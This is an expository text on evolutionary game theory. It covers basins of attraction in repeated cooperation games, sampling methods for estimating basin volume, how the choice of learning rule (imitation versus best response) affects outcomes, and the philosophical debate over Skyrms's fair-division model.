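DDC gains 0.42 on DDD against a DDC partner and loses 0.30 against a DDD partner. The ratio of these two differences is φ, and for any length m, with S = 0, it equals

φ = [(R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ⁻¹) − (T − R)] / P

The first term in the numerator is the benefit of cooperating for the next m − 1 rounds instead of repeating the hazing. The second term, T − R, is the immediate gain from cheating. The denominator is P because a lone cooperator gets nothing instead of P. In the example, δ + δ² = 1.71, so φ = (2 × 1.71 − 2)/1 = 1.42.

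The other six sequences all cooperate in at least one of the first two rounds. DDC and DDD behave identically against them, because both are still defecting when the partner first cooperates, which is when the restart comes. The difference between the payoffs of DDC and DDD therefore depends only on their own shares. DDD earns more than DDC if its share is more than φ times DDC's, and less if its share is below that.

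This gives an upper bound on the basin of Always Defect. If the ratio of DDD to DDC starts below φ, DDC earns more than DDD, so the ratio falls and can never rise above φ. But the ratio must grow without limit in any population that ends in universal defection. The basin of Always Defect therefore contains only starting points with a ratio above φ.

To find the volume of that region, Russell and colleagues generate random mixtures by drawing an independent number from an exponential distribution for each strategy and dividing each by their sum. This makes every mixture equally likely. Dividing by the sum does not change the ratio of two shares, so the question becomes how often one exponential number is more than φ times another. The probability is

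∫₀^∞ e^(−φt) e^(−t) dt = 1/(1 + φ)

For φ = 1.42 this is 41%. The same argument works for any m if we replace DDC with the sequence that starts cooperating only at the last move.

For m = 3 and these payoffs, the ceiling is also the exact size of the basin. Russell and colleagues prove this for all cases in which T + P is at least 2R, and here both are 6. DDC never earns less than any of the six other sequences, whatever the population. So wherever DDD earns more than DDC, it earns more than every other sequence and takes over. Their formal proof uses the ratio of all other players to defectors, which falls along every path that starts from such a population. Wherever DDC earns more than DDD, the same argument shows that DDC takes over. The two basins are therefore 41% and 59%.

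A population with only DDC and DDD would have the same division, with the threshold at a 41% share of DDC. Adding the other six strategies does not change it because DDD and DDC receive the same payoff against each of them. In contrast, adding Always Cooperate to Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect more than doubled the defection basin, because Always Defect receives a higher payoff than Tit-for-Tat against Always Cooperate.

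### Longer sequences

The ceiling falls as the sequences get longer. With the same payoffs, the formula gives:

| Length of sequence (m) | Ceiling on Always Defect basin, δ = 0.9 | Ceiling as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 19% | 14% |
| 7 | 13% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| No limit | 6% | 0% |

The basin of Always Defect therefore shrinks to zero as the sequences grow without limit and δ approaches 1. With δ fixed at 0.9, this argument guarantees only that the basin eventually falls below 6%. If δ is below 0.618, φ is negative for m = 3, and every mixed population ends in universal defection.

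A population outside the basin of Always Defect can still miss much of the payoff from cooperation. Always Defect is one of 128 sequences when m = 7, and many of the others defect for most of their length. With these payoffs and almost no discounting, 17 of the 128 are stable. Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 starting points for m = 7 and found that sequences with long hazing periods had the largest basins. If δ is 0.9, a pair that defects six times before cooperating earns an average of 2.06 per round, compared with 2.62 for a pair that defects twice.

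The most efficient stable sequence defects just often enough to deter cheating, which is twice with these payoffs. When m = 3 this sequence is DDC, and at δ = 0.99 its basin is 66% of all starting points. In further simulations with 100,000 points, Russell and colleagues found that the most efficient sequence's basin shrinks as m increases. Longer sequences allow more stable alternatives that defect where the efficient one cooperates, so a random mixture contains many players that exploit it.

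They also considered accidental restarts, in which an interaction restarts with probability ε even though the players' moves agree. The formula for φ stays the same except that δ(1 − ε) replaces δ, so accidental restarts act like extra discounting. With ε = 0.1 and almost no other discounting, the ceiling for very long sequences is again 6% instead of zero, though the true basin may be much smaller than this ceiling. If ε is at least (R − P)/(T − P), which is 50% here, no cooperative sequence is stable.

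### Measuring a basin by sampling

For most games with many strategies, nobody has an exact formula for the basins, so researchers estimate them by running simulations from many random starting points, as in the model of moral norms mentioned earlier.

The exponential draws in the restart proof sample the mixtures evenly, and a computer can generate each draw as the negative logarithm of a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Using the uniform random numbers themselves and dividing by their total produces too many balanced mixtures. With three strategies, one of them should hold more than 90% of the population in 3% of mixtures, but this method gives only 0.6%. It would therefore undersample the corners, where many questions about the spread of a new behaviour arise.

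If a share p of n starting points reaches an outcome, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). In percentage points:

| Starting points | True basin 50% | True basin 10% | True basin 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The number of strategies does not appear in the formula. As Schultz, Menck and colleagues point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016), sampling is therefore practical in spaces with many dimensions, although each path may take longer to settle. Small basins need more starting points for the same relative accuracy. For a basin of 1%, an error of 0.4 percentage points is almost half the basin's size, and reducing the error to a tenth of the basin's size takes about 10,000 starting points.

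The formula also fails when all or none of the points reach a given outcome, because it gives a standard error of zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which ran 200 simulations for each of 5,000 network nodes, used the Agresti–Coull correction to avoid this. The correction in its usual form adds about two successes and two failures, so a result of 200 out of 200 becomes an estimate of 99%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

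Simulating the paths introduces other errors. Populations that start near the boundary move slowly at first. In the two-strategy stag hunt, a population that starts one percentage point above the threshold takes less than 4 units of time to get ten points above it, while one that starts a millionth above takes more than 17. A simulation that stops too early leaves such paths unclassified or, if it assigns them to the nearest outcome, may misclassify them. Small numerical errors can also push a path across the boundary.

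When the boundary is a smooth curve, these errors affect only a thin strip around it. Schultz and colleagues tested harder cases from physics. One was a driven pendulum whose basins have a fractal boundary, which stays intricate at every magnification. Changing the numerical precision changed the outcome for some starting points, but the volumes estimated from 1,000 starting points mostly stayed within one standard error because the mistakes roughly cancelled. In another system, the basins are so intermingled that every neighbourhood of a point in one basin contains pieces of the others. There the mistakes did not cancel, and the estimates varied by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at a lower precision and checking that the change is smaller than the standard error. Two-dimensional replicator systems, such as games with three strategies, should not produce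 boundaries of this kind, but the check takes little computation.

A simulation can also go wrong because its list of possible outcomes is wrong. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) studies the replicator equation in games where each player has a separate population. Each combination of the players' strategies can be drawn as a dot, with an arrow to any dot that one player would prefer to reach by changing their own strategy. A group of connected dots that no arrow leaves is a sink equilibrium. Every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so the number of attractors is finite. Researchers had conjectured that each sink equilibrium has its own attractor, but Biggar and Papadimitriou constructed a two-player game with two sink equilibria and only one attractor. Anyone who listed that game's outcomes from the diagram alone would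 expect two basins when there is only one.

### A grid of 45,451 populations

With three strategies, a grid can cover the whole triangle, which replaces drawing points at random. Li and colleagues did this for the game with protective cooperators at ω = 0.9. Full cooperation and full defection are still stable there, and so is a mix of about half protective cooperators and half defectors. This mix first appears when ω is about 0.53. Full defection remains stable however effective the protection is, because a lone protective cooperator cannot meet the quorum of two.

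They divided each side of the triangle into 300 steps, which gives 45,451 mixtures, and followed each one for 180 units of time in steps of 0.1. They assigned a mixture to an outcome only if it ended within a millionth of that outcome. Every mixture met this test except the population made up entirely of protective cooperators, which is an unstable equilibrium and therefore stays where it is. Halving the time step or following the paths for 300 units of time changed no classifications.

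The resulting map has three regions whose boundaries pass through the saddles, as the theory predicts. Populations that start with mostly defectors end in full defection, and populations reach the protective outcome only if they start with a substantial number of protective cooperators. Li and colleagues published the map but no percentages for the three basins. Estimating them by counting grid points would require an allowance for the edges, which contain 900 of the 45,451 mixtures (2%) but have no area. A population on an edge lacks one of the strategies and can never acquire it under the replicator equation.

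Grids quickly become impractical as the number of strategies grows. With nine strategies, steps of ten percentage points give 43,758 mixtures, and 300 steps per side would give almost two quadrillion.

### Two thousand random starts

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used random starting points for a game with nine strategies. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or keeps it all. Each strategy is a short text that explains how its owner decides, and the dictator can consider the recipient's text. A large language model reads both texts and determines what the dictator would do. Every strategy plays both roles against every other, and the results form a table of payoffs.

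Glass then let a population evolve on that table. His rule makes each strategy's new share at each step proportional to e^(20 × payoff), unlike the replicator equation, so the population moves quickly toward whatever currently earns the most, and no strategy ever disappears completely. He drew 2,000 starting mixtures uniformly. Of these, 79.6% ended at one stable mixture and 20.4% at another, with a standard error of √(0.796 × 0.204/2,000), or 0.9 percentage points.

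| Strategy | How it decides as dictator | Larger basin (80%) | Smaller basin (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares with those who would share with it | 33% | 30% |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, but not with those who share unconditionally | 33% | 1% |
| Conditional cooperator | Shares with those who reciprocate | 33% | under 1% |
| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | under 1% | 19% |
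| Generous | Always shares | under 1% | 17% |
| Two strategies that share with those who seem cooperative | Judge the recipient's text | under 1% each | 17% each |
| Selfish | Never shares | under 1% | under 1% |

Both outcomes are cooperative but differ in whether unconditional sharers survive, so the 80% figure is not a probability of cooperation. It also doesn't measure how likely universal selfishness is. Nobody in an entirely selfish population gains by switching, but the population is not at rest under Glass's rule, because a little of every other strategy always returns.

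Sampling cannot find the saddle between the basins, since almost no starting point leads there. Glass found it by solving directly for mixtures that his rule leaves unchanged, and it is 74% Mirror. To describe the boundary, he fitted a straight line to the simulated outcomes. The population goes to the smaller basin roughly when Chivalry's starting share exceeds 10% plus 1.3 times that of Cooperation coalition. Those two shares alone predict the outcome for 91% of starting points, and all nine shares together predict it for 94%. If every strategy starts with an equal share of 11%, Chivalry is below the roughly 24% it would need, so the population goes to the larger basin.

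The standard error of 0.9 points reflects only the random choice of starting points. Two other language models disagreed with the original judge on 2 and 3 of the 81 decisions, respectively, and a different set of nine texts would give a different payoff table. Using more starting points would not reduce the uncertainty from the judge or the texts.

### Return after a shock

Physicists and climate scientists also use basin volume, but they often consider a system that is already in a desirable state and suffers a random shock, rather than a population that starts at random. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, defined basin stability as the probability that the system returns to that state. Basin volume had earlier been interpreted as the likelihood of arriving at a state. The two probabilities are equal if the shocks have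 the same distribution as the starting points.

One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon. Trees help produce the rain they need, so forest cover grows if it is above a critical level and disappears if it is below. The critical level rises as the climate becomes drier. If it rises from 20% to 60% cover, and every level of cover after a shock is equally likely, the basin stability of the forest falls from 80% to 40%. But the forest recovers from a small disturbance at the same speed as before, because that speed depends only on the rates at which trees grow and die. The recovery rate near full cooperation in a stag hunt can also stay the same while the basin shrinks.

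Menck and colleagues also applied the measure to networks of 100 coupled oscillators, whose state is described by 300 numbers. They used 500 random shocks for each estimate, which keeps the standard error below 2.3 percentage points. The usual analysis of small disturbances ranks random networks above regular ones for keeping the oscillators synchronised. Basin stability gave the opposite ranking, and they suggest that real power grids and neural networks are a compromise between the two.

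The measure depends on how large the shocks can be. The oscillators have no natural limits on their state, so Menck and colleagues had to choose a region to draw from, and they reported that another choice gave qualitatively the same results. That will not always be true. In the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, suppose that a shock turns a random fraction of an all-cooperating population into defectors, with every fraction up to some maximum equally likely. Cooperation recovers if at least two thirds still cooperate. Apply the same kind of shock, with the roles reversed, to a population of defectors:

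| Largest possible shock | Full cooperation recovers | Full defection recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the population | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

Menck and colleagues recommend combining the measure with a realistic, non-uniform distribution of shocks where one is available. If shocks never affect more than a third of the population, the two equilibria are equally safe, even though one basin is twice as large as the other.

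## How the learning rule changes the outcome

Most of the basins measured so far were calculated with the replicator equation, which describes people who copy others who earn more. People can also work out for themselves which strategy would earn the most. With two strategies, this makes no difference to the basins. With three or more, it can halve the cooperative basin or nearly eliminate it, even though the game and its stable equilibria stay the same.

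### Best-response dynamics

Suppose that at any moment a small fraction of the population reconsiders, and that everyone who does so switches to the strategy that earns the most against the current population. If that strategy is b, the shares change according to

dx_b/dt = 1 − x_b, and dx_i/dt = −x_i for every other strategy i

When people switch only to the current best response, b, they leave every other strategy at the same relative rate, however much it earns. The population therefore moves in a straight line toward the corner where everyone plays b, and the ratios between the other strategies stay constant. If another strategy becomes the best response on the way, the path turns toward that strategy's corner. Under the replicator equation, every strategy that earns more than the population average grows, so the second-best strategy can grow too.

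With two strategies, both rules increase the share of whichever earns more, so they have the same threshold and basins and differ only in speed. With three, the population can move in many directions within the triangle of possible mixes, so two rules that both favour the best strategy can still take it along different paths.

### Hunting stags, whales or hares

Golman and Page show this with a stag hunt that has two ways to cooperate. For example, people could hunt stags together, hunt whales together or hunt hares alone. Hare hunters always earn 3. Stag and whale hunters earn 1 + 5x, where x is the share of the population in the same hunt. Everyone hunting the same animal is a strict equilibrium, with a payoff of 6 for stags or whales and 3 for hares.

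A cooperative hunt has a higher payoff than hunting hares if more than 2/5 of the population takes part. Under best-response dynamics, the strategy that is best at the start stays best, because its share grows while the others shrink. The population therefore ends up hunting hares exactly when both cooperative hunts start below 2/5. In the triangle of possible starting points, the region where a given hunt starts above 2/5 is a smaller triangle with sides 3/5 as long, so it covers 36% of the area. The two smaller triangles overlap in 4% of the area, so the population reaches cooperation from 36 + 36 − 4 = 68% of starting points and hare hunting from the other 32%.

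In a population with 38% stag hunters, 30% whale hunters and 32% hare hunters, the three groups earn 2.9, 2.5 and 3, and the average is 2.81. Under best response, everyone who reconsiders takes up hare hunting, and both cooperative hunts die out. Under the replicator equation, stag hunting grows too, because 2.9 is above the average. It gains from the decline of whale hunting, soon passes 40% and takes over. With only two strategies, the second best is also the worst, so it always earns less than the average and cannot grow under the replicator equation.

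The ratio method from the previous section gives the size of the effect. Let u be the ratio of stag to hare hunters and r the ratio of whale to stag hunters. The replicator equation then reduces to

5r(1 − r) du/dr = 2 − (3 − 2r)u

The boundary of the hare basin is the solution that runs from u = 2/3 at r = 0 to u = 2 at r = 1, together with its mirror image. Numerical integration gives the basin an area of about 27%, compared with 32% under best response. The two rules lead to different outcomes from only about one starting point in twenty, and in every such case imitation leads to cooperation. Golman and Page prove more generally that, with two or more cooperative actions, each cooperative equilibrium has a larger basin under the replicator equation than under best response, and that the larger basin contains the smaller one.

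Adding more ways to cooperate eventually makes cooperation less likely, because it spreads the potential cooperators too thinly. With the same payoffs, best-response dynamics gives:

| Cooperative options | Starting points that lead to cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 6% |

Golman and Page prove that, under both rules, the basin of the safe action expands to cover everything as the number of options grows, provided the safe payoff is above 3. They also show that, under imitation, turning a useless option into a workable one can destroy cooperation. Suppose a hunt pays 1 + 10x, hares still pay 3, and two hunts start with 19% of the population each, just short of the 20% each needs. If one hunt is useless and always pays 1, the average payoff is 2.6, so the other hunt, which pays 2.9, grows past its threshold. If both work, the average is 2.96,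 so both shrink and hares take over.

### Unconditional cooperators in the repeated game

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows a larger difference between the rules. In the four-round game of Schweitzer and Behera, with Tit-for-Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, the total payoffs are:

| Your strategy | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat | Partner plays Always Cooperate | Partner plays Always Defect |
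|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Always Cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 8 | 20 | 4 |

Let t be the share of Tit-for-Tat and c the share of Always Cooperate. Tit-for-Tat earns more than Always Defect when 5t − 7c > 1. Under best response, cooperation wins exactly when this inequality holds at the start, because whichever of the two strategies earns more at the start continues to earn more. The starting mixes that lead to cooperation make up 4/15, or about 27%, of the triangle of possible mixes.

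Under the replicator equation, the boundary is a different straight line, 5t − c = 1. A population on this line stays on it and moves toward the saddle, where 20% play Tit-for-Tat and the rest defect. The cooperative basin covers 8/15 of the starting mixtures, or 53%, exactly twice as large. This agrees with the earlier finding that about half of the starting mixtures lead to defection.

The outcome depends on how quickly unconditional cooperators disappear relative to Tit-for-Tat players. Suppose the population starts with 35% Tit-for-Tat, 15% Always Cooperate and 50% Always Defect. Defectors earn 7.8, Tit-for-Tat earns 7.5 and unconditional cooperators earn 6. Under best response, people abandon Tit-for-Tat as quickly as Always Cooperate, so the ratio between the two stays the same and the population ends in universal defection. Under imitation, Tit-for-Tat grows from the start because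 its 7.5 is just above the average of about 7.4, while Always Cooperate shrinks. Once defectors have few unconditional cooperators to exploit, Tit-for-Tat earns more than Always Defect and takes over.

### Predators and naive cooperators

A game can also have a strategy that no one plays at any equilibrium but that decides which equilibrium the population reaches. Golman and Page describe a community where people can share the work of looking after domesticated animals. If no one can be trusted to guard a neighbour's animals, this form of cooperation is naive, because thieves will take them. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, analyse a stag hunt that includes both a naive and a predatory action. N sets the stakes:

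| Your action | vs. safe | vs. cooperative | vs. predatory | vs. naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

The only stable outcomes are everyone playing safe and everyone playing cooperative. Predators can't survive by exploiting each other, and the naive action always earns less than the safe one.

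Let N = 100 and start with a quarter of the population in each action. The safe action earns 2, the cooperative action 26 and the predatory action 2,500, while the naive action loses 2,500. Under best response, everyone who reconsiders becomes a predator, and the other three shares shrink by the same factor. The payoff to predation falls as naive players disappear. When it reaches 2, the same as the safe payoff, naive players and cooperators are each down to 0.02% of the population, and cooperation earns just 1.02. The safe action then becomes the best response and remains so.

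The same steps prove the general case. If the naive share starts at n and the cooperative share at k, the payoff from predation falls to the safe payoff when the naive share reaches 2/N². The cooperative share is then 2k/(nN²), so cooperation earns 1 + 2k/(nN). This is below 2 whenever nN > 2k, which holds for almost every starting point if N is large.

Under the replicator equation, an action spreads when it earns more than the population average. Predators gain exactly what naive players lose, so their payoffs cancel, and only the safe and cooperative actions contribute to the average. If cooperators make up at least 1/N of the population, they earn at least 2, and safe players earn no more than that. Cooperators therefore earn more than the average and keep growing until they take over. Predators may multiply at first, but they grow at the expense of naive players. Under best response,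 they also draw players away from cooperation.

These two arguments also give bounds on the volumes, using the exponential formula from the game with restarts for the best-response column:

| N | Cooperative basin, best response | Cooperative basin, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 17% | at least 73% |
| 100 | at most 2% | at least 97% |
| 1,000 | at most 0.2% | at least 99.7% |

In this game, higher stakes make the learning rule decisive, even though they also make cooperation more rewarding. The benefit of cooperation grows in proportion to N, but the temptation to prey on the naive grows in proportion to N², and only best responders follow that temptation to the exclusion of everything else.

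### A game where best response finds the better equilibrium

Imitation does not always lead to the better outcome. Golman and Page constructed a game with three actions, here called Low, High and Neutral, in which it almost always leads to the worse one:

| Your action | vs. Low | vs. High | vs. Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| High | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

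Everyone earns 1 if all play Low and 2 if all play High. Both outcomes are strict equilibria, but High loses heavily against Low.

With N = 10 and a third of the population starting in each action, Low earns about −3, High about −331 and Neutral 0. Under best response, people move to Neutral, and Low and High shrink in the same proportion. Low can't recover, because the ratio of High to Low stays the same and a Low player loses 10 in each meeting with High. High's losses come only from meeting Low, so once Low's share falls below 2/N³, or 0.2%, High earns more than 0, becomes the best response and takes over.

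Under the replicator equation, High players lose so much that the average payoff falls to about −111. Low earns −3, so it spreads, and High quickly disappears. Low then beats Neutral and takes over. Golman and Page prove that Low grows from any starting share above 1/N if some of the population plays High. At N = 100, best response leads to High from at least 96% of starting points, while imitation leads to Low from at least 98%.

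Golman and Page concede that games like this one are unlikely to arise in the real world, and they consider the stag hunt with predators closer to real situations. But even in that game, the two learning rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point only as the payoffs grow without limit. The difference is smaller when payoffs are moderate. In a three-action coordination game that Haruvy and Stahl used in laboratory experiments, Golman and Page found that the two rules' basins differ only slightly.

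### When the rules have to agree

In both extreme examples, the best response at almost every starting point is an action that cannot last, such as predation or Neutral. Golman and Page prove that something like this is necessary. Their result applies to a series of games, such as those obtained by raising N. It concerns an equilibrium whose action always earns more than the average within some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and this neighbourhood must be the same for every game. If the two rules almost never lead to the same outcome in the limit, then that action must be the best response at almost no starting point.

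If the action were the best response in a region of lasting size, part of that region would lie within the safety margin. From there, best response would take the population straight to the equilibrium. Imitation would take it there too, because the action earns more than the average and continues to as it spreads. Those points would therefore be in the equilibrium's basin under both rules.

The safety margin of an equilibrium, meaning the share of the population that must deviate to upset it, matters here. Golman and Page originally stated the condition for all strict equilibria and had to publish a correction. In the game with predators, universal cooperation has a fixed margin, but the margin of the safe equilibrium is about 1/N, which goes to zero as N grows.

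Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, gives two conditions under which the basins for the two learning rules must overlap. One is that the game has an unstable equilibrium in which every strategy is present, like the earlier mixture of 40% stag, 40% whale and 20% hare hunters. The other is that imitation never moves a population out of the region around the stable equilibrium where that equilibrium's strategy is the best response. In some games the basins coincide exactly. If people choose among three conventions and earn 1 for matching and nothing otherwise, the convention that starts with the most followers wins under both rules, so each convention's basin is one third of the possible starting mixtures.

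### Which rule people follow

Imitation requires people to know how well others are doing, while best response requires them to know how the whole population behaves and to calculate the payoff of every strategy against that behaviour. Golman and Page infer that people should use best response only in games they understand.

The evidence on simple games mostly fits this view. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) reports an experiment in which a large group played a coordination game, with two subgroups preferring different equilibria. Behaviour was highly consistent with best response to the current situation, and deviations became smaller over time. Golman and Page cite an experiment by Cheung and Friedman that favoured belief-based learning over the replicator equation, but they note that the rules often fit laboratory data almost equally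 well. This is unsurprising where the games have only two strategies.

Outside the laboratory, the spread of innovations looks more like imitation. Under the replicator equation, a better strategy used by a share x of the population spreads at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Under best response, the rate is proportional to 1 − x, so the strategy spreads fastest at the start. Real adoption curves are usually S-shaped, as imitation predicts, although Golman and Page point out that a mixture of the two rules would produce the same shape.

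In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) observed how 400 students changed strategy over 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, played in groups of 16. In 15 of the 25 groups, each student had the same four neighbours throughout. At the start, 62% of these students' choices matched the rule of copying the most successful player in the neighbourhood, counting oneself. This is weak support for imitation, because a random choice between the two strategies would match the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues' model treats 76% of choices as random in the first round and about 30% in the last. Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy if it had earned much more, as the replicator equation assumes. Yet about a quarter of students whose four neighbours were all using the same strategy as they were switched anyway, although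 they had no neighbour to copy.

Best response does no better in this experiment. Defection is always the best response in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, but 70% of the students cooperated at the start. Other experiments conflict with both rules. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and evolutionary dynamics*, found that people often switched to strategies that were earning less. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which people responded more to others' actions than to their earnings, and they recommend models in which people learn from the results of their own actions.

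The learning rule may also vary between societies. Golman and Page suggest that people in collectivist societies may know more about their neighbours' success and therefore imitate more, which would help them cooperate in stag hunts. Molleman and Gächter, in *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, provide evidence that societies differ in how people learn from each other, but it remains a conjecture that this difference leads populations to different equilibria.

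### Mixing the rules

If some people imitate and others best respond, the size of the cooperative basin need not lie between its sizes under the two rules alone, which are 27% and 53% in the four-round game, for example. Golman (2010) shows this in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*. In his model, people who reconsider use the replicator rule with probability p. Otherwise they "imitate the best", copying a person they meet only if that person plays the current best response. By itself, "imitate the best" follows the same paths as best-response dynamics, at a different speed.

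His game has five actions and a parameter N for the stakes:

- Bad loses N² against everyone.
- Lure earns N against Bad and nothing otherwise.
- Risky earns ln N, but loses heavily against the next two actions.
- Moderate earns 1 against itself, almost 1 against Steady and nothing otherwise.
- Steady earns almost 1 against everyone.

Universal Risky, universal Moderate and universal Steady are all strict equilibria. From almost every starting point, Lure is the best response at first, but it becomes less attractive as people stop playing Bad.

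If everyone imitates the best, Moderate and Steady shrink as fast as Bad. By the time Lure stops being profitable, too few people play Moderate or Steady to make Risky unprofitable, and Risky takes over. Under the replicator rule, Bad is so much worse than everything else that Moderate and Steady both spread early on. They keep Risky unprofitable, and Moderate then wins because it gains more as it becomes common. When people use both rules, Moderate and Steady shrink, but more slowly than Bad, and enough people still play them to make Risky unprofitable. Steady earns more than Moderate as long as Lure is common, and it becomes the best response when Lure declines. Steady then takes over, which happens from at most a tiny fraction of starting points under either rule alone.

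Golman proves this for any p between 0 and 1 as N grows without limit. But his proof requires enormous stakes when people rarely use the replicator rule. If they use it only 1% of the time, the proof covers no starting points until N is around 10²⁸¹. With an even mixture, it covers most starting points by N = 10,000.

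## Whether basin volume is a probability

The stag hunt's cooperative basin covers one third of the possible starting points. Treating that fraction as the probability of cooperation assumes that a population is equally likely to start anywhere. Philosophers examined this assumption most closely in a debate about how norms of fairness evolved.

### Dividing a cake

Skyrms started the debate with his book *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his game, two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Most people who play this game in a laboratory demand half, and Skyrms wanted to explain why.

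If everyone demands half, anyone who switches alone does worse. But a population can also settle into a mixture of demands. Suppose the cake is ten dimes, and two thirds of the population demand 4 while one third demand 6. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 6 get it only when they meet someone who demands 4, which is two thirds of the time, so they also average 4. A newcomer who demands 5 gets it two thirds of the time and averages 3.3, so the newcomer's strategy can't spread.

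Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran the replicator dynamics on this game from 100,000 random starting points.

| Where the population settles | Average earnings (dimes) | Starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 4 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 3 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 2 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 1 | 38 |

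Fair division wins from 62% of starting points, with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Alexander and Skyrms got between 57% and 63% when they divided the cake more coarsely or more finely. For Skyrms's version with only three possible demands (a third, a half and two thirds), numerical integration of the replicator equation gives about 72%. Fair division wins from more than half of the starting points in all of these versions, but its share depends on which demands the modeller allows.

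### The critics and the reply

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, closely reproduced Skyrms's diagrams with their own model, which pairs individuals from a finite population. They did not dispute the simulations, but objected that fair division is the more likely outcome only if every starting state is equally probable, and that nobody can judge how robust a result is without some idea of the appropriate starting conditions. They also doubted that a probability somewhat above one half would explain much, and would have liked to see fair division take over with probability one.

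Skyrms supposed that people are somewhat more likely to meet others who make the same demand. If a player meets someone of their own kind with probability e = 0.2, and a random member of the population otherwise, fair division takes over from every mixed starting point, so the distribution of starting points no longer matters.

D'Arms and colleagues asked why all players would tend to meet their own kind. Players who demand half the cake gain by meeting each other. "Greedy" players, who demand two thirds, get nothing when they meet each other, so they would rather not. "Modest" players, who demand a third, get it from anyone. The effect on a mixture of modest and greedy players depends on how much a newcomer who demands half would earn there, compared with the third of the cake that the others earn on average.

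| Who sorts, with e = 0.2 | Newcomer who demands half earns | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | stable |
| Everyone seeks their own kind | 0.35 | unstable |
| Only those who demand half seek their own kind | 0.30 | stable |
| Those who demand half seek their own kind, and greedy players avoid theirs | 0.25 | stable |

In simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, the mixture's basin was about 67% larger in the last case than in the one before it. It grew by roughly another 13% when they reduced the payoffs of players who were choosy about partners. Skyrms's version is also sensitive to the amount of sorting. If everyone seeks their own kind, the newcomer earns ½(e + ½), which is more than a third only if e is above 1/6.

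Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, conceded much of this, agreeing that with random pairing the model's power to explain egalitarian norms is "not impressive". He argued that a locally stable equilibrium explains only how an outcome was possible, while a globally stable one, which the population reaches from every mixed starting point, comes close to explaining why it was necessary. He also showed that some of the result survives a change of learning rule. Every population in which more than 70% demand half evolves to fair division under any rule that always increases the share of the most successful strategy, but such populations make up only 9% of the triangle of possible mixtures.

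He suspected that more sorting by both groups would make the mixture unstable again, but this appears to be wrong. If players who demand half seek each other out and greedy players avoid each other to the same degree, the newcomer earns 0.25 at every e below one half. D'Arms and colleagues likewise found that increasing both kinds of sorting together enlarged the mixture's basin.

Alexander and Skyrms gave a better reply by changing who meets whom. They placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played with eight neighbours and copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When they kept the copying rule but replaced the neighbours with random strangers in every generation, fair division took over in only 68% of runs.

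Neighbours make a difference because a cluster of fair players expands at its edge. A greedy player at the edge of a group that demands 4 and 6 faces three fair players and gets nothing from them, so they earn at most 30 from their other five neighbours, while the fair players behind the edge of the cluster earn 40. Every run that failed to reach fair division began with fewer than 17 fair players out of 10,000. This result depends much less on the choice of distribution, although it is least secure when almost no players are fair at the start.

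### Counting the same strategy twice

The assumption that all mixtures are equally likely also depends on what counts as a separate strategy. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, pointed out that Skyrms's list left out strategies that randomise. They added Mix, which demands either a third or two thirds, with equal probability. Both Mix and demanding half are evolutionarily stable. If all mixtures are equally likely, adding Mix lowers the average starting share of people who demand half from a third to a quarter, although nothing has made demanding half less appealing.

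The problem is clearest when the added strategy is an exact copy. In the stag hunt with x* = 2/3, defectors can be given two labels, Defect A and Defect B. Both kinds earn and behave the same, so cooperation still wins exactly when cooperators start above two thirds. But the starting points now fill a triangle instead of a line. The part where cooperators hold more than two thirds is a smaller triangle with sides one third as long, so it covers (1/3)², or 1/9, of the area.

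If Cooperate is copied instead, defection wins when defectors make up more than one third of the starting population. This is true in (2/3)² = 4/9 of the triangle, so the cooperative basin is 5/9.

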